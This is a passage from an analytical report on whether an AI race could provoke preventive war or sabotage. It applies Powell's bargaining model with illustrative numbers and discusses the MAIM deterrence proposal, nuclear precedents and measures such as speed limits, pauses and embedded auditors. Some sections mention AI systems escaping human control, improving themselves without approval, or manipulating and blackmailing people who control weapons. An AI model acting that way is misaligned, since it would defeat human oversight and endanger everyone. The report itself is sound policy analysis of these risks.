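B is the present value of everything the states have to divide. M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states, respectively, could expect from fighting. δ is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the states save by not fighting.

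Suppose the states divide benefits worth 10 a year and δ is 0.9, so that B is 100. As before, they start with equal chances of winning, and war destroys a fifth of the value. Each can expect 40 from fighting, which leaves a surplus of 20. The rising state's chance of winning then goes from 50% to 90%, either within a year or in equal steps over ten years:

| | Shift within one year | Shift over ten years |
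|---|---|---|
| What the rising state could expect from fighting next year | 72 | 43.2 |
| The same, at today's value | 64.8 | 38.9 |
| Shift in power (left side) | 24.8 | −1.1 |
| Bargaining surplus (right side) | 20 | 20 |
| Outcome | The declining state attacks | A bargain is possible |

In the fast case, the rising state could offer the declining state the whole 10 this year. But from next year on, the rising state could get 72 by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to leave more than 28. That 28 is worth 25.2 today, which brings the full offer to 35.2, less than the 40 the declining state expects from attacking now. In the slow case, the rising state can make concessions for years before it becomes much stronger.

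A slow shift is safe only if governments discount the future heavily enough. If they discounted it by 1% a year instead of 10%, the declining state would do better to attack at once even in the ten-year case, because a decade of concessions would matter little compared with the long period of weakness afterwards. Powell's condition compares one year with the next, so a forecaster should also apply it to the whole shift as a single step.

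The destructiveness of war matters as much as the speed of the shift. In the fast case, attacking is worthwhile only if war destroys less than about 24% of the value at stake, and a nuclear war would destroy far more. A limited attack with a small risk of escalation might be equivalent to losing only 5%. A rise of 11 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning would then justify it, compared with 33 points for the more destructive war. But Powell's model assumes that fighting settles the matter for good. Sabotage might only delay the leader, so these figures overstate its appeal.

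Powell describes another motive that doesn't depend on a sudden shift. Arming forever to deter a threat can cost more than trying to remove it. A state that had to match the leader's spending on data centres every year might reason this way.

AI makes promises of restraint especially hard to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a penalty large enough to deter a government today might look trivial once AI had made that government far richer and stronger. Its intentions could also change if new leaders took over or the current ones grew more ambitious as dominance came within reach.

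This arithmetic does not show how much a lead in AI research would raise the chance of winning a war. Four years of extra progress might raise it by 40 percentage points or by almost nothing.

### Fear of domination and fear of an accident

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, describes two motives a trailing state would have for intervening. The leader might keep control of a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI, which would endanger every state, including the leader.

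The same event can affect a rival's fear of domination and its fear of an accident differently. If the trailing state steals the leader's model, it has less reason to fear domination but more reason to fear an accident, because two organisations now run the dangerous system. A believable promise not to attack anyone does nothing to prevent an accident. Good evidence that the AI is under control removes the fear of an accident but may make domination look more likely. Even allies who completely trust the leader's intentions might worry about an accident.

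Powell's condition applies to the fear of domination, where one state gains what the other loses. Neither state wants to lose control of its AI, so if both thought loss of control was likely, the leader would have its own reasons to slow down. A clash over this risk is more likely to come from disagreement about how large it is. Better evidence could settle that disagreement but would not solve a commitment problem.

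Competition can still make a leader accept a risk it recognises. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. By comparison, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

A short interval strengthens both motives. The leader would gain power faster and have less time to find faults in one model before building the next. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely if a state hands AI research entirely to AI and lets it run at full speed. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about the probability, quoting a 2023 review that found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

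### Whether superintelligence would be decisive

Patell and Guest define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from a lesser advantage that would let a state subdue others without overcoming their nuclear deterrents. A cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure would be one example of the lesser kind.

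They argue that the advantage would be greater because superintelligence would speed up all military research, not just provide one new weapon. It might find a way to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build defences that could stop a retaliatory strike. They compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Chan and colleagues likewise argue that a decisive lead could severely erode the checks states place on one another's power.

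Both papers argue that a decisive advantage is possible, but neither shows that any of the weapons would work. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the probability above 50% if one country develops superintelligence alone, but this is its author's personal judgement.

In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues against this in detail. To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Suppose the enemy has hidden 100 weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one survived. The attacker couldn't test the whole operation beforehand, so it couldn't know these probabilities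 with any confidence.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder cheaply, by adding decoys, choosing routes at random, or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If the attacker had a perfect missile defence, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with that of the United States but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

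A cyberattack might disable every weapon at once, but Fearon argues that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he regards mass mind control as fanciful.

Slow deployment is another obstacle. Even a very good design for a drone swarm is useless until someone builds factories, trains crews and makes thousands of small decisions about how to use it. A leader that gains four years of research in six months can't also build four years' worth of submarines in that time. The delay protects a rival less well against cyberweapons, because a state can deploy software much faster. Delay can also hurt the defender, since new decoys and launchers take time to build as well.

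Fearon argues convincingly that superintelligence would not soon let a state safely invade or disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The argument is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons. It also doesn't rule out the leading state winning disputes that its rival doesn't consider vital enough to risk nuclear war over. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize territory in some cases, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make a crisis there more dangerous.

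We can't rule out that a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent with a weapon no one has imagined. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about how it might do so may be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That is a reason to doubt any confident answer, including the answer that the advantage would be decisive.

### Acting on a forecast

A rival has to decide before it knows who is right, so its decision depends more on its beliefs than on the truth. Mueller argues that the fear that another state is about to gain a disarming first strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Similarly, a government might attack because it expected superintelligence within a year, even if the feedback loop was about to fade.

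A government could have reason to attack even if it thinks a short interval unlikely. Suppose it gives a one-in-three chance to the fast shift in the example and otherwise expects no change. The expected rise in its rival's chance of winning is then about 13 percentage points, which is enough to justify the attack with losses of 5% but not the war with losses of 20%. Waiting for better evidence would usually be wiser if the government could still act in time, but a short interval leaves it less time to wait.

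Foreign governments may also attribute a company's ambitions to its home government. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American power. Official rhetoric encourages this view. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI.

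A rival's analysts would find it hard to check such fears. They can read METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, but not the redacted evidence about what was causing this or how long it might last. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller and Fearon, thinks the main danger is a long period of this ambiguity, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, also in that collection, replies that speed leads companies and states to cut corners. Openness would help most if the interval were in fact long, because it would correct an exaggerated fear, but it might confirm the rival's fears if the interval were short.

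Governments can also underestimate superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely for now. They think the risk of war would rise sharply if it became clear that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

### Three decisions about nuclear programmes

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Menachem Begin's government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make material for nuclear weapons, and that bombing it later would spread radioactivity over the city. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and was already at war with Iran. The case suggests that states act when they see a single vulnerable target, little time left to strike and a weak opponent. The strike didn't end Iraq's nuclear ambitions, and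 Iraq went on to build a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium.

A leading AI company is a harder target in most of these respects. Its chips may be spread over many sites, and the leading companies operate in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. The clearest similarity is that the time to attack is limited, because an attack after superintelligence arrived might come too late.

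The United States considered similar action against China. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one the next month. A State Department study had concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't matter enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack.

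In Powell's terms, American officials expected only a small shift in power, since the United States would remain far stronger for years. That suggests a rival would also hold back if it expected AI to give the leader only a modest or gradual advantage. The precedent is less reassuring if the rival expects the leader to make several years of progress in months.

Before 1949, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and could have tried to preserve it by force. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But the United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response. American intelligence also thought the Soviet Union would probably not have a bomb until about 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

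This case suggests that states may let even a large shift happen if acting has serious drawbacks and they think they have time. A government that expected the interval to last ten years might do nothing even if it lasted only one. The case is also evidence against assuming that a leader will fight to keep its monopoly. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider the overall probability of preventive war low, but think a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A trailing state might therefore have to consider the risk of being attacked as well as whether to attack.

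Iraq, China and the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons at the time, and the United States still left the last two alone. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over apparently harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. American leaders could see those missiles in photographs and had no doubt about their purpose, whereas a training run in a data centre would be much harder to interpret.

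## Judging whether threats of sabotage would deter

A trailing state that fears the leader's superintelligence could threaten to sabotage the project before it is finished. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on such threats to deter any state from seeking AI dominance. Whether it works would depend heavily on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, because a rival has to notice what the leader is doing, decide to respond, and do enough damage before superintelligence arrives.

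### The proposal

Under MAIM, states would act against AI projects that threatened to upset the balance of power. The main trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines this as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to today's AI-assisted research.

They single out full automation because it could quickly lead to both outcomes a rival fears: domination by the leader and loss of control. Ordinary AI products carry much less of either risk, so a rival could leave them alone.

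A rival would start by spying on the project and might then covertly interfere with it. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the leader a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to discuss in advance what would provoke them, and to build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people.

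They present MAIM partly as a description of the existing situation. States already spy on one another's AI projects and could already disrupt them, so in their view the world is approaching a stand-off like the nuclear one. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed setting out the proposal, is more cautious and predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognise the possibility.

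In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. One answer is that governments don't yet expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. MAIM is therefore a better description of what states could do to each other than of what they are doing now.

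### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Each side protects enough weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first, and both can wait. MAIM requires a state to act before the harm occurs. Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, in which neither side attacked the other because neither could launch a successful first strike.

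In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable trigger, a clear view of incoming missiles and near certainty that retaliation would succeed. They find each of the seven missing or doubtful for AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need all of them. Since sabotage isn't retaliation, the rival doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The prospect of sabotage can also deter the leader even if it would never learn who was responsible. They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though Iran, unlike the United States or China, has no nuclear weapons. They also set a lower standard of success, holding off a dangerous race for some years until states can agree on something more stable.

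This answers the objections that depend on retaliation. A harder problem is that a government applying MAIM has to respond to a forecast of what a project will become, rather than to something that has already happened, such as a missile launch it can see. An error in its estimate of the interval could lead directly to a mistaken attack.

### A threshold the rival can see

A threshold is useful only if the leader must cross it to reach superintelligence and the rival can tell when that happens. MIRI doubts that a rival could tell when research is fully automated, because companies automate it gradually. A leader could hand a few more tasks to AI each month, a tactic strategists call salami slicing, and no single step would seem worth a war.

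The dispute over Anthropic's twofold threshold shows how hard the judgement would be. Even METR, working inside the company, couldn't settle the dispute, and a foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement from much poorer data.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes how a rival could raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. It might see a country stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that the country was racing to superintelligence. Or it might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm that mattered more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less hardware than they expected. A leading country that feared sabotage would also have a reason to spread false information understating its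 progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threshold doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. States could clarify their thresholds in talks, and if talks failed, a rival could start with minor sabotage to show the leader that it had gone too far.

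The example shows that a state can be vague about its response. But everyone would notice if the American grid went down, whereas a rival might not notice that a company had automated its research, and being vague about the response wouldn't make that easier to detect.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular. The rival needs inspections to see whether the leader has crossed the threshold, but until it can see that, its threat gives it little power to demand them. The rival could make a different threat, such as attacking targets unrelated to AI, but states have strong reasons to resist that kind of blackmail.

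### A threat the leader believes

The leader might deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

Missile strikes would be even more dangerous. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, notes that China apparently has no long-range missiles that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. American commanders might therefore mistake a conventional strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

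Defenders of MAIM reply that a rival wouldn't start with missiles. Cyber operations between great powers are already routine, and a state could show that it was serious by escalating one step at a time. Attitudes could also change. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also think a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

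The reply is convincing for the lower steps of the ladder. Covert sabotage is believable because it is cheap and deniable, but it may not achieve much. Physical attacks could achieve more, but the leader has less reason to believe a rival would risk them. Secrecy is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that hidden cyberattacks could leave a state unaware that a rival had already compromised its systems, so that both sides entered a confrontation expecting to win.

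*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable.

### A delay long enough to matter

MIRI expects sabotage to slow an AI project rather than stop it. Developers monitor their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In war games about AI that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly.

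The size of the slowdown depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose an attack destroys the same share of the invented company's chips for running copies and for experiments, with λ at 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute:

| Share of chips destroyed | Research effort at σ = 1 | Research effort at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 11% | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 1.0 |
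| 94% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

At σ = 0.5, destroying half of the chips returns research to its pace before automation, while at σ = 1 the attacker has to destroy 94% of them. Sabotage is therefore most effective when compute is a severe bottleneck, but then the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence is long and the rival has the least reason to hurry.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe sabotage could cause long delays. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few huge data centres, and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Even a short delay could be valuable to a rival. If the leader is moving at 8 times the old pace, it would lose as much progress in a one-month halt as used to take eight months.

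A delay that helps the rival may still not deter the leader. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme voluntarily or a rival sabotages it. The state might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, and a failed attempt leaves it 10 worse off than not trying. Trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 91% chance of success. If sabotage works only half the time, the rival has to make failure leave the leader 100 worse off to deter the attempt. It could do that only by threatening things other than the AI project. MIRI expects MAIM to drift from making the project fail to punishing the state behind it, and considers punishment much more likely to escalate.

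The 91% figure assumes that the leader cares only about the average outcome. MIRI acknowledges that cautious leaders might give up even if the risk of losing a huge investment were much lower. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can be useful even if the leader keeps going. The threat could push the leader towards less dangerous methods than full automation, and make it spend money on protection instead of research.

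Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The first two alone give a 42% chance of the delay. These are one person's rough guesses, but they suggest that sabotage is more likely to slow the leader than to make it give up.

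### A reward for restraint

A threat deters only if the leader expects to be better off complying. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of being attacked if it automates its research and a 60% chance if it doesn't, because the rival can't reliably tell the difference. Restraint then lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points, and the leader may lose its lead. Attacks prompted by false alarms therefore weaken deterrence as well as doing direct damage.

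The leader also has to believe that its rival won't use the pause to overtake it. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably agree to limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. If China raced ahead while sabotaging the leader, it would probably provoke escalation. Any such deal faces the commitment problem, though shared dangers could make one easier to reach. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that growing risks from misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of the technology could create conditions for cooperation.

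The trailing state needs reassurance as well. Patell and Guest suggest that making it more confident that the leader wouldn't trample it might be enough to avert a preventive war. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, but acknowledges that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that wary rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, and that threats would make such restraint enforceable. Their argument is plausible if the states have time to turn the threats into an agreement.

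### Six months to respond

Suppose a rival needs six months to detect automated research, decide what to do and carry out an attack. It may need longer. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, even with the company's help. A foreign agency would have to work from outside and then convince its own government.

The table applies the six-month delay to three of the intervals calculated earlier, each of which assumes that superintelligence takes ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency. The last column shows when the rival would have to start if it wanted to act before the fifth doubling was complete:

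| Interval | Initial speed-up and q | Doublings complete when the rival acts | Time left until superintelligence | Latest start for acting by the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 20 and 0.9 | All 10 | None | 4.4 months before full automation |
| 9.5 months | 8 and 1 | 6.3 | 3.5 months | 5 weeks before full automation |
| 99 months | 2 and 1.2 | 1.5 | 93 months | 22 months after full automation |

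If a rival has a six-month delay and the interval is 2.5 months, its attack comes three and a half months too late. An interval that short is probably unrealistic, but the attack would also be too late if the interval were five months.

If the interval is 9.5 months, the rival acts barely in time, and its attack achieves less than it would have at the start. By then the leader's algorithms are about 80 times as efficient as on the day of full automation. If the attack destroyed nine-tenths of the leader's chips but left its algorithms intact, the leader would still have about 8 times as much effective compute as it started with. (It might have less in practice, since some algorithms work well only at large scale.) If the interval is 99 months, efficiency has risen less than threefold when the rival acts, so the same attack would leave the leader with less than a third of its original effective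 compute.

In the 99-month case, the rival also has nearly eight years left, so it can start with minor sabotage, see how the leader responds, and bargain. The ladder takes time because each step is supposed to give the leader a chance to reconsider. A rival with three and a half months left might have to skip the lower steps.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this problem manageable because most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years, not the days or weeks that some critics fear. They say this would give rivals plenty of time. Years would be enough, but if the interval lasted only months, the outcome would depend on whether the rival could respond faster than the leader progressed. They don't estimate how long a response would take.

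A very long interval causes a different problem for MAIM. Delaney points out that a fast transition might catch China unprepared, but a slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. A state in no danger of being dominated would have little reason to risk starting a war through sabotage. MAIM therefore works best if the interval is long enough for a rival to respond but short enough that the rival fears being dominated.

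### Acting on early signs

A rival that expects a short interval can't wait for full automation. To act by the fifth doubling, it has to start responding five weeks before full automation in the 9.5-month case, and more than four months before in the 2.5-month case. There is no fully automated research to detect at that point, so the rival has to rely on signs that could also come from ordinary business.

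Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is about to automate all of its research. Large chip purchases and heavy use of AI agents would appear in 90% of cases where it was, and 40% of cases where it wasn't. After seeing these signs, a rival should put the chance at 20%, so four out of five attacks based on them would target a company that wasn't about to automate its research.

Better evidence, such as reports from several employees that people no longer choose the experiments, might come after full automation. If such evidence appeared in 90% of cases where full automation had happened and 5% of cases where it hadn't, the chance that it had happened would be 67%, and one attack in three would be a mistake.

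A rational government might still attack on the weaker evidence. Suppose the risk of escalation makes an attack equivalent to a loss of 15, and the attack prevents a loss of 100 if the threat is real. Attacking is then better than doing nothing if the threat is more than 15% likely to be real. If the government expects an interval of 99 months, it loses little by waiting for the better evidence. If it expects 9.5 months or less, waiting could make the attack useless, so it attacks when the threat is 20% likely to be real.

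If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, the government would attack only if the chance of a real threat were above 30%, so it would hold back. More effective sabotage makes threats to use it more credible, but it also makes attacks in response to false alarms more likely.

The leader can work this out too. Arnold's AI Frontiers article describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, and so considers attacking first. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also notes that a state that reached superintelligence in time could prevent an attack, so the threat of one gives the leader a reason to hurry.

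A rival could shorten its delay by preparing its response in advance. In the 9.5-month case, a rival that cut the delay from six months to two would act after about two doublings instead of six. But it would lose some of the time it needed to check the evidence, and an automatic response would leave no time to find a mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would endanger peace in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gets states to talk about their thresholds. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine. Talks about thresholds could prevent some false alarms, but a public promise to attack could cause others, because a government that had made such a promise would find it harder to hold back when the evidence was ambiguous.

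### Hidden chips and better algorithms

A leader that expected sabotage could spread its training over many sites or move its data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would slow the leader down. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that a rival could threaten to attack a large underground data centre during construction. The rival would again have to act on early and ambiguous evidence, before anyone knew what the data centre would be used for.

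RAND's researchers favor the kind of protection that MAIM's supporters want to discourage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the industry so that no rival could expect a first strike to succeed.

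Which approach is safer depends on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields. If so, a rival that can't sabotage the leader loses little in any one year and can try to catch up. If the transition takes only months, well-protected data centres might leave a frightened rival to choose between accepting defeat and launching a much larger attack. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has probably doubled makes it somewhat less safe to assume a slow transition, although a doubling is far from an intelligence explosion.

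Better algorithms could eventually make large data centres less necessary. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 400 in five years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to carry out forbidden AI work, and treats the time to build a secret data centre as an open question. Algorithmic progress shortens the breakout time without construction that satellites could photograph.

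However, a hidden project would need enough chips to run many copies of its model, as would a thief who stole one. With too few chips, the project might automate its research without anyone noticing but still improve its AI too slowly to reach superintelligence first.

### Setting the threshold earlier

MIRI proposes fixing this by moving the threshold back to the production of advanced chips, or to their concentration in large data centres. Factories and data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so a rival that needed six months to respond could act in time even if full automation would lead to superintelligence within weeks. The rival also wouldn't have to guess what the chips were for, because the rule would forbid the concentration itself.

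This rule would restrict a great deal of harmless AI as well as dangerous AI, and MIRI accepts that some benefits of advanced AI would come later. The leader would also have to comply before anyone had shown that its project was dangerous. To stay effective, the limit would have to tighten as algorithms improved. At the recent rate of improvement, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 33,000 after a year to prevent the same training run.

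The leading companies also own very large numbers of chips. The invented company automated its research without buying new ones, so a ban on further construction wouldn't have stopped it. An early threshold might therefore require states to shut down existing chips or put them under supervision.

Hendrycks and Khoja allow for such a change. If full automation turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a threshold, they would have states use MAIM's inspection arrangements to enforce earlier thresholds. States would need to set up those arrangements before full automation, when they might still disagree about how soon superintelligence would follow.

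## Measures that would weaken the case for intervening

A trailing state's reason to intervene depends on how much power would shift to the leader, how fast, how clearly the trailing state could see it happening, and what share of the outcome it could still expect. A government choosing among measures can ask which of these factors each measure would change.

Many of the proposals come from two documents. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, listed options for governments that want to monitor and restrain automated research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

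### A speed limit

One of the options is what Chan and colleagues call "a speed limit on capabilities growth", a cap on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. It changes how fast power shifts but not how much eventually shifts. Suppose regulators hold the invented company's speed-up at 2 instead of 8. If q is 1 and superintelligence takes ten doublings, the rival's position changes as follows:

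| | Speed-up of 8 | Speed-up held at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 9.5 months | 38 months |
| Leader's gain in six months, in years of algorithmic progress at the old pace | 4 | 1 |
| Doublings complete if the rival acts after six months | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Time left at that point | 3.5 months | 32 months |
| Latest start for acting by the fifth doubling | 5 weeks before full automation | 13 months after full automation |

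The rival gains 28.5 months, so it no longer has to act on ambiguous early signs and can watch the automated company for more than a year before deciding. It could also use the time to build data centres, automate its own research, negotiate or prepare better sabotage, though it would have less reason to carry out the sabotage.

The extra time also makes a bargain easier. In the earlier example of a one-year shift in power, the leader's best offer was worth 35.2 to its rival, which could expect 40 from attacking. If the same shift takes three years, the leader can give up all the benefits for those three years, which are worth 27.1 today. It can still credibly leave the rival 28 afterwards, worth 20.4 today. The full offer is worth 47.5, so the rival does better to accept it than to attack.

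A cap does less to prevent a limited attack. If attacking destroys only 5% of the value, the rival can expect about 48 from attacking, while the leader can offer only about 38 over a three-year shift. The shift would have to take about five years for the leader to be able to offer enough.

A cap fails if it binds only the leader. Suppose the rival ignores the cap and automates its research six months after the leader. It then runs at a speed-up of 8, overtakes the leader two months later, and reaches superintelligence when the leader has completed only four of the ten doublings. A leader subject to a cap would therefore want proof that its rival was obeying it too. Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in advance, so that states could agree to pace progress "without fear of falling behind".

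The leader could also break a cap quickly. With λ at 0.5, σ at 1 and equal weights on labour and compute, lowering research effort from 7.9 to 2 would require the invented company to cut its fast copies from 10,000 to 40. Those 40 copies need only 800 of its 200,000 inference chips. The company could rent out the rest and move them back to research at any time, so an annual inspection would not reassure anyone. A cap of 2 might also require real companies to slow down. If METR's main estimate is right, AI may already have made Anthropic's research on algorithms about 2.4 times as fast.

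Requiring people to approve each step is another way to limit the pace. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI could improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. It is unclear what would count as meaningful approval, since someone who approved a thousand changes a day without reading them might satisfy the rule but not slow anything down.

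### Pauses

A pause temporarily stops the shift in power and may let the trailing side catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

A pause gives away more of the leader's advantage if the rival can automate its own research. Suppose the invented company pauses for six months when it is four years of progress ahead. If its rival has just automated and reaches the same speed-up of 8, the rival closes the gap. If the rival has too few chips to automate, it makes up only six months. A short pause would therefore help rivals that cannot automate the least, although they are the ones with the most to fear from the leader.

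A company can also pause one project without slowing its research much. When OpenAI restricted its Astra work in August 2026, other projects took up most of the freed chips. Those left over were only about 9% of what the Astra work had been using. A rival that wanted reassurance would need to see how the company was using all its chips.

Pausing the training of new models isn't enough once AI can do the research. The invented company's existing copies could keep looking for better algorithms. If they kept up the initial research effort, with a speed-up of 8 and β at 0.4, they would double algorithmic efficiency about four times in six months. The next training run could then start with algorithms about sixteen times as efficient, and a rival that had relaxed during the pause would face a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can automate much of AI research,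 because after that a treaty would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which requires more intrusive inspections.

### Reports and embedded auditors

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report much of the data needed to estimate the interval, such as how they divide research spending and how much of their research is done by AI. Companies would also report incidents involving internal AI systems and explain how they decide to use those systems more widely. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to measure.

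Governments could go further and place independent auditors inside the companies. The paper cites the American regulators of nuclear power and national banks as models. It suggests that the strictest requirements should apply to companies whose AI is best at AI research.

These measures would inform the leader's own government, but a rival would learn from them only if it received the results and believed them. To that end, Chan and colleagues suggest that countries consider norms for reporting early-warning signs.

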